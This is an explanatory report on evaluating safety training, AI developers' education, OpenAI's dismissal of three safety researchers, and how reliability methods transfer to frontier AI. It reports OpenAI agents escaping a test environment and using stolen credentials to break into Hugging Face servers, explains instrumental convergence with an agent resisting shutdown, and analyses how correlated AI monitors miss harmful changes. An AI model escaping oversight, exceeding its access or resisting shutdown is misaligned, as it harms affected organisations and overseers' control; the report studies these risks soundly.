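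Research on workplace training goes further. Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, combined 157 studies from many industries. The average effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Level | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Liking the training | 0.92 |
| Learning | 1.18 |
| Behaviour at work | 0.61 |
| Safety results | 0.26 |

An effect of 1.18 means the average trained person knows more than about 88% of untrained people. At 0.26, the equivalent figure is about 60%. Different studies contributed to each row, so the size of the drop is approximate, and the safety results include health and well-being as well as accidents. Bisbey and colleagues also found generally weaker effects when the training aimed to protect people outside the organisation rather than its employees, which matters for engineers because their first duty is to the public.

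### Why accident counts are nearly out of reach

Suppose plants with untrained engineers have one catastrophe per 10,000 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant running for one year), and training halves the rate. Researchers compare two equal groups of plants. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the training really works this well. The total number of accidents they need, D, is about

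D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)² = 31.4 / 0.48 ≈ 65

The formula uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two accident rates because the uncertainty of that logarithm depends almost entirely on the number of accidents. If accidents are independent, the logarithm of a count of N has a variance of about 1/N. With D accidents split roughly evenly, each group has D/2, so each variance is about 2/D. They add up to 4/D, and the standard error is the square root, 2/√D.

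A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would fall short by chance. Increasing the true difference by another 0.84 standard errors raises the share of studies that reach significance to 80%. The true difference, ln 2 or about 0.69, must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is 2/√D, where D is the number of accidents, so solving 0.69 = 2.8 × 2/√D gives 65 accidents.

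If untrained plants have one accident per 10,000 plant-years and training halves that rate, a group in which half the plants are trained would average 0.75 accidents per 10,000 plant-years. Observing 65 accidents would take about 870,000 plant-years. A country with 10,000 such plants would need about 87 years and would have to leave half of them untrained throughout.

A realistic study of 1,000 plants over ten years would be nearly useless. There is a 47% chance that neither group would have a catastrophe, and a 14% chance that the trained plants would have more catastrophes than the untrained ones.

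Halving the rate is also optimistic. Suppose training raises the share of engineers who notice a certain kind of design flaw from 40% to 70%, which would be an excellent result in a classroom. If half of those who notice get the flaw fixed, the share of flaws that remain falls from 80% to 65%. If such flaws cause one catastrophe in five, the total number of catastrophes falls by about 4%. Detecting a change that small would take more than 20,000 catastrophes, so a good course could save lives without anyone being able to show it from accident records.

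The effect of training is much easier to measure with more common events. If researchers count something that happens 100 times as often, such as small leaks, and training halves that too, they need only 8,700 plant-years of data.

### Substitutes for accident counts

Leading indicators are measures that should change before accidents do, such as the number of overdue inspections. They are useful because, as Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues (2022) point out in *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, a workplace can be full of unsafe practices that have not yet caused an accident. One common indicator is safety climate, the employees' shared view of how far their organisation supports safe work. A study by Ajslev and colleagues, described in *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers' Safety*, found that people who reported more problems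 with safety climate were more likely to report an accident at a two-year follow-up.

That link does not show that the same indicator predicts explosions. Indicators also lose their value when managers' bonuses depend on them, because a manager can clear overdue inspections by rushing them.

The number of near-miss reports depends partly on people's willingness to report. Suppose a plant has 100 near misses a year and staff report 20% of them. After training, the plant has 80 near misses and staff report half. Reports double from 20 to 40 although the plant has become safer. Reports can also fall while a plant becomes more dangerous if the company rewards departments for having few reports.

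An audit of hazard analyses checks whether a HAZOP team had the right people, covered every section of the plant and followed up its actions. It can catch careless work, but a complete record doesn't guarantee a good analysis. The fertiliser plant's HAZOP produced 436 actions and still missed the valve that contributed to the fire. An auditor could find some omissions by asking a second team to analyse one section without seeing the first team's record, but this would not reveal hazards that both teams missed.

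In a seeded-fault exercise, a teacher hides known errors in a set of drawings, such as an alarm that shares a sensor with the control loop, and counts how many the students find. This is probably the best direct test of whether students can find hazards, because the teacher knows where the errors are. It is also practical, since about 63 students in each group are enough to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation with 80% power, if the teacher can assign students individually at random.

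Students who are asked to find planted faults in a drawing search harder than an engineer with a pile of routine drawings. Teachers can also only plant faults that they have thought of, so the exercise does not test whether students would find a new kind of danger. And a student who marks every valve as dangerous will find every fault, so teachers should include drawings with nothing wrong in them and count false alarms.

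In blind scoring, the people who mark students' HAZOPs do not know which students took the course. This prevents them from giving trained students the benefit of the doubt, though they may still recognise phrases the course teaches. Scores can also reward long lists over important findings. Having two people mark each HAZOP separately would at least show how much the score depends on the marker.

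Students who score well on a classroom HAZOP may not do as well on a real plant either. One teacher told Ford and colleagues that the hardest part was finding industrial drawings for such projects. Another said students practise HAZOP and LOPA but lack the industry experience to really understand the causes and effects involved. Students who work on a simplified plant may do well because it has fewer hazards to miss.

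### What workplace training achieves

The best-known evidence on teaching methods is *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006), which combined 95 studies with a total of 20,991 participants. It sorted training into three groups by how engaging it was. The least engaging training consisted of lectures, pamphlets and videos. Moderately engaging training gave learners feedback or used programmed instruction. In the most engaging training, learners watched someone demonstrate the right behaviour and practised it themselves.

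As training became more engaging, workers learned more and had fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, a later paper on measuring engagement, gives the earlier researchers' overall estimate that the most engaging methods had about three times the effect of the least engaging. The results for behaviour at work were less clear, though all three kinds of training improved it.

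The studies were quasi-experimental, meaning researchers generally did not assign people to training at random. A company that pays for hands-on practice may also buy better equipment, so some of the benefit the review attributes to practice could come from the equipment.

Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, included only randomised trials and found 22. They judged the evidence that training improves behaviour to be strong, but found insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries or illness, and advised against expecting large effects on either. *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010), a summary from Robson's institute, the Institute for Work & Health, adds that there were too few good studies to recommend one type of training over another. The case for engaging methods is therefore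 plausible and supported by a lot of data, but most of that data comes from weaker study designs.

Engineers would also like to know whether engaging methods have a bigger advantage when the hazard is severe. Burke and others have suggested that the danger of a job may affect how well different ways of training motivate people. Hutchinson and colleagues tested a related question, whether safety training of any kind has more effect in dangerous industries, using 100 groups of workers:

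| Outcome | Effect in low-risk industries | Effect in high-risk industries |
|---|---|---|
| Following safety rules | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Doing more than the rules require | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Motivation to work safely | 0.39 | 1.12 |
| Safety climate | 0.01 | 0.36 |

Training improved attitudes more, and behaviour less, in high-risk industries than in lower-risk ones. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that people in obviously dangerous jobs are already careful, so their behaviour has less room to improve. Whether training seems to work better in dangerous industries therefore depends on whether researchers measure attitudes or behaviour.

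These results do not compare lectures with practice, so they cannot settle the question about severe hazards. The high-risk group is also broad, including healthcare, because of violence and harmful substances, as well as industries with fires and explosions. Fifty-nine of the 100 groups had no control group, only measurements of the same workers before and after training. Only three studies reported accidents or injuries, too few to include.

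*In Search of Concrete Outcomes* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2020) found 35 studies that counted injuries, and 17 of them reported a significant reduction, including four of the eight randomised trials. Programmes that combined several measures, or did more than lecture, generally had better results. Neither of the two randomised trials in farming found a significant benefit, and only one of the construction studies did. Some of the null results may come from studies that were too small and so recorded too few injuries to show an effect, which is also why counting catastrophes fails.

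Fourteen of the 35 studies only compared injuries before and after the training. Suppose a factory averages ten injuries a year and its managers introduce training after a bad year with 16. The next year's total will probably be closer to ten even if the training does nothing. If it is ten, the managers will report a fall of nearly 40%. Li and colleagues rated all 14 studies at high risk of bias.

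Training is also only one of several ways to prevent accidents. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of 100 studies, concludes that engineering controls, including removing a hazard or replacing it with something safer, reduce accidents more than other approaches. These controls work best when they don't depend on workers' decisions. This is evidence for teaching design engineers to remove hazards first, since a safer design protects workers even when their own training fails.

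### Has process safety education reduced accidents?

Papers on process safety education sometimes state that it has made industry safer. Butler-Morton and Bodnar, for example, write that teaching the subject in universities "has led to a decrease in the likelihood of future incidents". They cite two works. One is a literature review by Mkpat, Reniers and Cozzani (2018), *Process safety education*, whose abstract discusses university curricula and recommends more collaboration between universities, industry and government, but mentions no accident data. The other, from 2024, is about students role-playing with a customised chatbot. Neither a review of curricula nor a classroom exercise can show that plants had fewer accidents.

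Elsewhere in the paper, Butler-Morton and Bodnar more carefully describe accident prevention through education as something other researchers hypothesise. The hypothesis is reasonable, because T2's owners did not recognise a reactive hazard and a course could have taught them to look for one. But researchers do not seem to have linked chemical engineers' university courses to accidents at the plants where they later worked. Such a study would be difficult even if accidents were common, because a large plant employs engineers from many universities and few plants would have only trained or only untrained staff.

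The closest study, *Effect of occupational safety and health education received during schooling* (Boini, Colin and Grzebyk, 2017), followed 755 apprentices and vocational students in France through their first two years of work. Those who said they had received safety education at school had about half the injury rate of the others (a ratio of 0.51).

The finding is encouraging but uncertain. About 91% of the participants reported having had safety education, so the comparison group had only 65 people, 27 of whom could not remember whether they had. People who paid little attention in safety lessons may be more likely to forget them and more likely to get hurt. The researchers also used a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction in injuries. A conventional two-sided interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 1.1, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Employers' safety training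 for new staff showed no link with injuries.

The participants worked in shops, kitchens, building sites and other places, so we can learn little about explosions from their injuries. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a later review of young workers' safety education, states that "structured and active" education significantly reduces accident rates, and takes its injury rates from the French study. But that study compared people who remembered any safety education with people who did not, and did not test whether active teaching works better.

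### A checklist for reading an evaluation

1. Did the researchers measure opinions, learning, behaviour at work or accidents? A claim about accidents needs accident data.
2. If they counted accidents, how many were there? With far fewer than 65, a study will probably miss even a halving of the rate.
3. Were the accidents catastrophes, or cuts and falls?
4. Who was in the comparison group, and how did they get there? Be wary of volunteers, and of companies that started training after a bad year.
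5. How long after the training did the researchers test people?
6. Did the people scoring the results know who had been trained?
7. Could staff or students improve the measure without becoming any better at preventing accidents?
8. If the evaluation cites other work for its main claim, does that work contain the evidence?

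## What frontier AI developers are taught now

A company that wants to train its engineers for rare catastrophes needs to know what they have already learned. Outsiders can find out only part of what engineers at frontier AI companies have been taught, because universities and accreditors publish what students must study, but the companies publish little about how they train their own staff.

### Computing degrees

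Many AI developers studied computing, which ABET accredits under different rules from engineering. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) lists five abilities that every graduate should have. Four are analysing problems, building solutions, communicating and working in a team. The fifth is to recognise professional responsibilities and make judgments "based on legal and ethical principles". Every accredited degree must also cover security, privacy, and the effects of computing on people, organisations and society.

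ABET's engineering criteria name public safety among their general outcomes, but the computing criteria for bachelor's degrees do not, and they never mention hazards. The extra rules for particular degrees add some related content:

| Degree | Required content closest to safety or risk |
|---|---|
| Computer science | Nothing beyond the general rules |
| Cybersecurity | Risk, adversarial thinking and systems thinking |
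| Data science | Data ethics, including algorithmic fairness; privacy, security and stewardship |
| Artificial intelligence (proposed) | "Ethics and responsible AI" |

Cybersecurity students get the training most like that of chemical engineers, since they have to think about how a system could fail and who might make it fail. A computer science student could graduate without analysing a hazard.

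A computer science degree must include at least 15 credits of mathematics and statistics, including probability, which is more than enough to derive the rule of three. But teachers don't have to apply that mathematics to events that have not happened yet, so a graduate may know how to calculate a confidence interval and still treat 1,000 test runs without a failure as proof of safety.

Universities also consult advisory curriculum guidelines from the professional societies. The latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, makes "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" one of 17 areas of knowledge and includes ethical questions in most of the technical areas. This resembles the modules that did best in Frye and Streiner's survey.

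Accreditation has less influence on AI companies than on chemical plants. AI engineers do not need an accredited degree to be hired, and ABET's computing criteria stop at the master's level, while many researchers at these companies have doctorates. Doctoral students learn mainly from a supervisor and a research group, so what they learn about safety depends on which group they join.

### Degrees in AI

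ABET has been developing separate criteria for degrees in artificial intelligence and machine learning. The version it published for comment in October 2025 requires at least 42 credits of AI courses and nine of mathematics and statistics. The AI courses must cover seven basic topics, including deep learning, data, system architecture and "ethics and responsible AI".

The last of these is the only one that clearly concerns harm, and the criteria set no minimum time for it. A university could cover it with a few lectures on biased data, privacy and copyright. These are real problems, but a student who had studied nothing else would be poorly prepared to deal with an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers.

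ABET's computing commission approved the criteria in July 2026. CSAB (2026), the society that leads ABET's work on computing degrees, expected the criteria to receive final approval on 6 November 2026 and take effect in autumn 2027. A student who starts a four-year degree then will graduate in 2031.

According to CSAB, the commission has also proposed adding the responsible use of AI to the topics that every accredited computing degree must cover, which would affect many more students. The proposal is open for comment for a year, and ABET will not take final action before autumn 2027. Its wording concerns the use of AI, so a course on when to trust a coding assistant might satisfy it without mentioning how to build a safe system.

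### Courses on AI ethics

Universities can teach more than accreditors require, and many already teach AI ethics. *Ethics in AI Engineering Education* (Perez-Medina, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) searched nine databases for studies of such teaching in higher education between 2021 and May 2025. It started with 4,031 publications and kept 25 that described an actual attempt to teach the subject. Eight of the 25 came from engineering or computer science.

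Twenty of the 25 studies reported substantial improvements in students' ethical understanding. But a student who can explain why fairness matters may be no better at finding a dangerous flaw. Teachers who see no improvement from a new course may also be less likely to publish the result.

Only 11 of the studies tied their teaching to an established ethics framework. The most common were UNESCO's guidelines, the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the ACM code of ethics, each used in only a few studies. When McNamara and colleagues showed software developers the ACM code, it made no significant difference to their answers.

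Perez-Medina and colleagues left out teaching in companies and bootcamps, so their review cannot show whether AI companies' in-house training works.

### Courses on catastrophic risk

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is a textbook on catastrophic risks from AI by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. It covers the misuse of AI, competition between developers, accidents caused by poor organisation, and AI systems that escape human control. A chapter on safety engineering introduces fault trees, reliability, safe design principles, Leveson's approach and tail events, so readers meet many of the ideas that chemical and civil engineers learn.

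Reading about a fault tree is very different from drawing one for a real system, though. Even chemical engineering students can struggle to imagine a deviation as basic as reverse flow.

Outside universities, the non-profit BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety in which small groups discuss set readings. MATS, a research fellowship, places trainees with experienced AI safety researchers for a few months. This is something like the mentored practice that young civil engineers get, but MATS mainly trains researchers rather than teaching engineers who build products how to check their work.

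Either course would be hard to evaluate. Applicants already care about AI safety, so the share who later work in the field would be weak evidence of what the course taught them. Developers who join a product team without applying to such a course may learn none of its content, and they are the engineers a company would most need to reach.

### What AI experts know

The best figures on what AI experts know about catastrophic risk come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed 111 of them. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence".

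Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. An AI agent told to finish a month-long calculation has a reason to prevent anyone from switching off its server, even if nobody gave it a goal of self-preservation. Together, the two percentages imply that at least 57% of the experts thought researchers should worry about catastrophe but had not heard of instrumental convergence.

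If each member of a five-person hazard analysis team had a 21% chance of knowing the idea, there would be a 31% chance that nobody on the team did. Colleagues tend to have similar backgrounds, so the real chance is probably higher for many teams, though it is much lower for a specialist safety team.

The survey's least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such concepts. It concludes that efforts to communicate AI safety should start by teaching the basic concepts. That may be right, but concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about it. Some experts may also understand a concept without knowing its name. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that taught the concepts to only half of a group.

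The survey also predates July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. More AI developers have probably now thought about agents that seek unauthorized access, but knowing about this incident may not help them foresee the next one.

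### Training inside the companies

Outsiders cannot say how many hours frontier AI engineers spend on safety training, whether it includes emergency drills, or whether anyone tests what they learned. Companies may do much of this without publishing it. A company's published safety policy usually describes how it evaluates models and decides whether to release them. An engineer could work under a detailed policy without ever practising how to apply it.

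After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Korbak, Wang and Balesni are former OpenAI employees, and two of them worked on the investigation. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that it was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". If so, OpenAI's staff could not have rehearsed the procedures they were following.

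Writing rules during an emergency is understandable when nobody has seen one like it, but a company can decide in advance, without knowing the details of an incident, who will lead the investigation, which records to keep, and what staff may show to outside investigators.

The letter also describes how its three signatories came to work on safety. Tomek Korbak did a doctorate on aligning language models and worked at Anthropic, a rival company. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before co-leading OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

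All three learned largely by doing research alongside other specialists. The letter mentions no training in safety engineering, although short biographies might leave it out. Three people cannot represent the thousands who work at these companies, and engineers outside the safety teams probably had less exposure to the subject than these three did.

### Legal duties

No American or European law requires AI engineers to hold a licence, and the laws that apply mostly put duties on companies. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff dealing with AI systems had sufficient "AI literacy". It did not specify training hours, content or a test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and on national governments to encourage such literacy, so the current wording may differ.

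The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further for the most capable models. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the organisation and to give those people enough resources. It also lists signs of a healthy risk culture. For example, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys show that they know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.

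In the United States, the closest equivalent is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. As signed in September 2025, it requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It does not require companies to train engineers in risk.

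SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, and all frontier developers must inform these employees of their rights.

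That notice is the closest the law comes to requiring training. It tells safety researchers whom to contact about a danger, a step that engineering ethics courses also teach. A product engineer who notices the same danger may not be protected, because managing such risks is not part of the job. The paramountcy clause in engineering codes applies to every engineer who accepts the code, whatever their job.

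### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR, Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang worked on OpenAI's safety team. On 8 October they published their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

Each of them describes a different reason that OpenAI gave:

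| Researcher | OpenAI's reason, as the researcher describes it | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies as they stood |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it |

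According to the letter, Wang clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information for a September article in The Information, a technology publication, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They argue the article damaged their own work to get companies to agree on limits to AI designs that people cannot monitor. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and without details.

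OpenAI disputes their account. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a "thorough investigation" found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News reports that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company describes a pattern of misconduct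 but gives no specifics.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the company was still writing some of them and punished conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier. Outsiders have seen neither the policies nor the messages, and METR declined to comment. An employer may have good reasons not to publish details of a dismissal, but without them outsiders can't check its account. It would help to know what the written rules said at the time and whether OpenAI had fired people outside the safety teams for similar conduct.

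Either account could be partly true. Companies need to keep some information secret, including details that could help someone steal or attack a model. But outside investigators need sensitive information to do their work, so an employee who deals with them has to decide daily how much to share. An engineer in that position needs written rules and a named person to ask.

SB 53 might not have protected Korbak's contacts with METR even if he had used them to report a serious danger. The law lists the people to whom a covered employee can safely report, and a private evaluator is not among them. The letter does not mention SB 53, and much of what the three describe was routine work with outsiders rather than reports of a particular danger. Other employment laws could still apply.

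The researchers mainly worry that the firings will make their former colleagues afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise to give independent evaluators continuing access, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI says it remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

Politicians have taken up the dispute too. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026). A court could hold the company responsible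 without deciding why it fired the three researchers.

It is easier to find out whether OpenAI's staff are now more afraid to raise concerns than why the company fired their colleagues. OpenAI signed the European code of practice in 2025. An anonymous survey of the kind the code describes would show how safe employees feel raising concerns, especially if the company could compare the answers with those from before October.

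## Which engineering methods carry over to frontier AI

AI developers can borrow methods for rare failures from civil and chemical engineers, but each method relies on assumptions about the system, such as that a beam's strength can be measured or that a valve's failure rate is known. A frontier model has no obvious equivalent of either, so a developer who applies these methods without checking their assumptions can get a precise answer that is badly wrong.

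### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times for a dangerous behaviour, such as deleting a customer's files without permission, and never sees it. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers then use the model 10 million times, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 3,000 failures.

The true number of failures could be much lower. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass the whole test about 90% of the time, and would then fail about 100 times in 10 million uses. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

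Even that calculation holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Suppose the model has administrator access to a company's servers in one use out of 1,000, the tests never include this situation, and the model fails in a tenth of such cases. Ten million uses would then produce 1,000 failures, and no number of such tests would have revealed the problem. Attackers widen the gap between tests and use, because they search for inputs that make the model fail and then use them repeatedly.

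A count of failures also leaves out how bad they are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most failures of AI agents as harmless and a few as catastrophic, so a count of 3,000 could include a disaster or none.

### Passing once and passing every time

A steel beam that has carried a load will almost certainly carry it again, but an AI model can answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

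Given four tries, the same five models succeeded on every group of related questions. They had the ability, but did not use it reliably.

The strength of a clean test record depends on how many situations it covers and how often each is repeated. A tester who runs 100 questions 100 times each has 10,000 trials but has covered only 100 situations. If the model's failures depend mostly on the situation, the upper bound on its failure rate is closer to 3 in 100 than 3 in 10,000. Running each question only once, however, can miss failures that would appear on another try.

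Small error rates also add up when an agent works through a long task. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time.

Models do worse on the exam than they would on a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an error such as miscounting mugs is not dangerous. The 86% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would do something harmful, but the exam shows that one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

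Agents that carry out tasks have a similar problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports running 15 models five times on each task in two sets, one of web research and one of customer service. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. They handled technical faults such as tool timeouts well, but several did worse when a user rephrased the request. The most capable models broke fewer safety rules, but the customer service set had only 26 tasks, far too few to reveal rare failures.

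Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report safety violations separately, much as engineers plot accidents by size. Otherwise, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average score.

### Where the reliability index works

Calculating the reliability index requires a load, a strength and data on how much each varies. For a model's behaviour, the load might be the difficulty of users' requests and the strength the model's resistance to mistakes, but nobody can measure both on one scale. Attackers also look for a model's weakest point, unlike the wind that loads a building. A new release can also change the model's strength abruptly.

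The index does suit some of the systems around a model. Suppose human reviewers can check an average of 1,000 flagged agent sessions a day, with a standard deviation of 100. The agents produce an average of 700 flagged sessions, with a standard deviation of 150. The index is

β = (1,000 − 700) / √(100² + 150²) = 300 / 180 ≈ 1.7

If the number of alerts per day and the number reviewers can handle both follow the normal distribution and vary independently, reviewers will fall behind on about one day in 20. A company can count both from its own records and see whether it needs more reviewers before it deploys more agents. The estimate is still least reliable for rare, extreme days, because a serious incident could produce thousands of alerts at once.

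Outsiders cannot do this calculation for real companies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examined what frontier developers publish about their internal coding agents. Among other things, this material does not show whether reviewers have enough time for the volume of code that agents write.

### Safeguards that share their faults

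Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) requires safeguards that fail independently. Suppose coding agents attempt ten harmful changes a year, and a monitoring model and a second model that reviews the code each miss 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, a harmful change gets through 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

If the monitor and the reviewer are copies of one model, the reviewer will probably miss many of the same harmful changes. If there are 10 harmful changes a year, the monitor misses 1% of them, and the reviewer misses 70% of those, then 10 × 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.07 get through each year, or about one every 14 years. Under the cautious rule in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst would give the reviewer no credit and estimate one every ten years.

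The best evidence on shared faults comes from programs that AI agents wrote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 human programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and often made the same mistakes. This time, five coding tools running 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages. Forty-eight of the 69 programs passed a first screening and then ran on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many made the same geometric error, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

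Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But if the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. Voting removed most of the mistakes made by only one program but left the mistakes that programs shared. Nearly every trio that failed at all failed on about 419 inputs.

Using different tools did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared pairs in which both programs failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool and in 87 of 158 pairs from different tools. The experiment covered one specification with some difficult and ambiguous parts, so other tasks may produce less overlap.

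Copies of one model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model bet on the answers to questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Adding copies hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/0.68, or about 1.5. The ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%).

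Models from different companies also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate the problem for safeguards, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Multiple-choice questions give a cleaner comparison. According to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

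Models may make more of the same errors as they improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes, defends and tests software, cites research that found models' errors become more correlated as their capability rises. The same research found that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself, which is a bad property in a monitor.

A developer can measure the overlap by planting known attacks and counting how many both safeguards miss, but a precise estimate takes many attacks. If the monitor misses ten of 1,000 planted attacks and the reviewer misses seven of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the overlap is roughly 35% to 93%. Developers gain more by adding a different kind of safeguard, such as ordinary software that refuses to delete files whatever the model asks.

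Human reviewers fail differently from models, but their errors are not fully independent of the models' errors. Carlucci and colleagues point out that reviewers often read the agent's explanation of a change before or alongside the code, and may then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code on its own merits.

### Fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment

A fault tree needs a list of parts that can fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that engineers cannot divide a neural network into such parts the way they can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. They also note that an AI system can fail in new ways that the fault tree does not include.

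Developers can still use fault trees for the equipment and software around the model. For example, an agent might escape its test environment if it tries to leave, the environment has a flaw, and the monitor misses the attempt. An analyst could estimate the probabilities of the last two from security tests. But multiplying all three probabilities as if they were independent would be a mistake, because an agent that tries to leave will look for a flaw, and a capable one may find flaws that the security testers did not.

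Wisakanto and colleagues keep the structure of probabilistic risk assessment but replace exact probabilities with broad ranges. Assessors go through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and write scenarios in which each leads to harm. They give every scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, from at least 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. Assessors who disagree widely compare their reasons, and the final report uses the highest estimate left after that discussion.

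The report shows the highest risk level among the scenarios, so averaging cannot hide an alarming one, but it does not show the total risk. If ten separate scenarios each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, their total is about 1 in 100, but the highest is still 1 in 1,000. Nuclear analysts calculate the total by adding up the branches of their event trees.

Wisakanto and colleagues published an early test version of the method as a spreadsheet, before they had any full case studies. Experts who reviewed it liked how it breaks scenarios into steps. Nobody has yet shown that separate teams using it would reach similar estimates, which the seven teams assessing the ammonia store had trouble doing.

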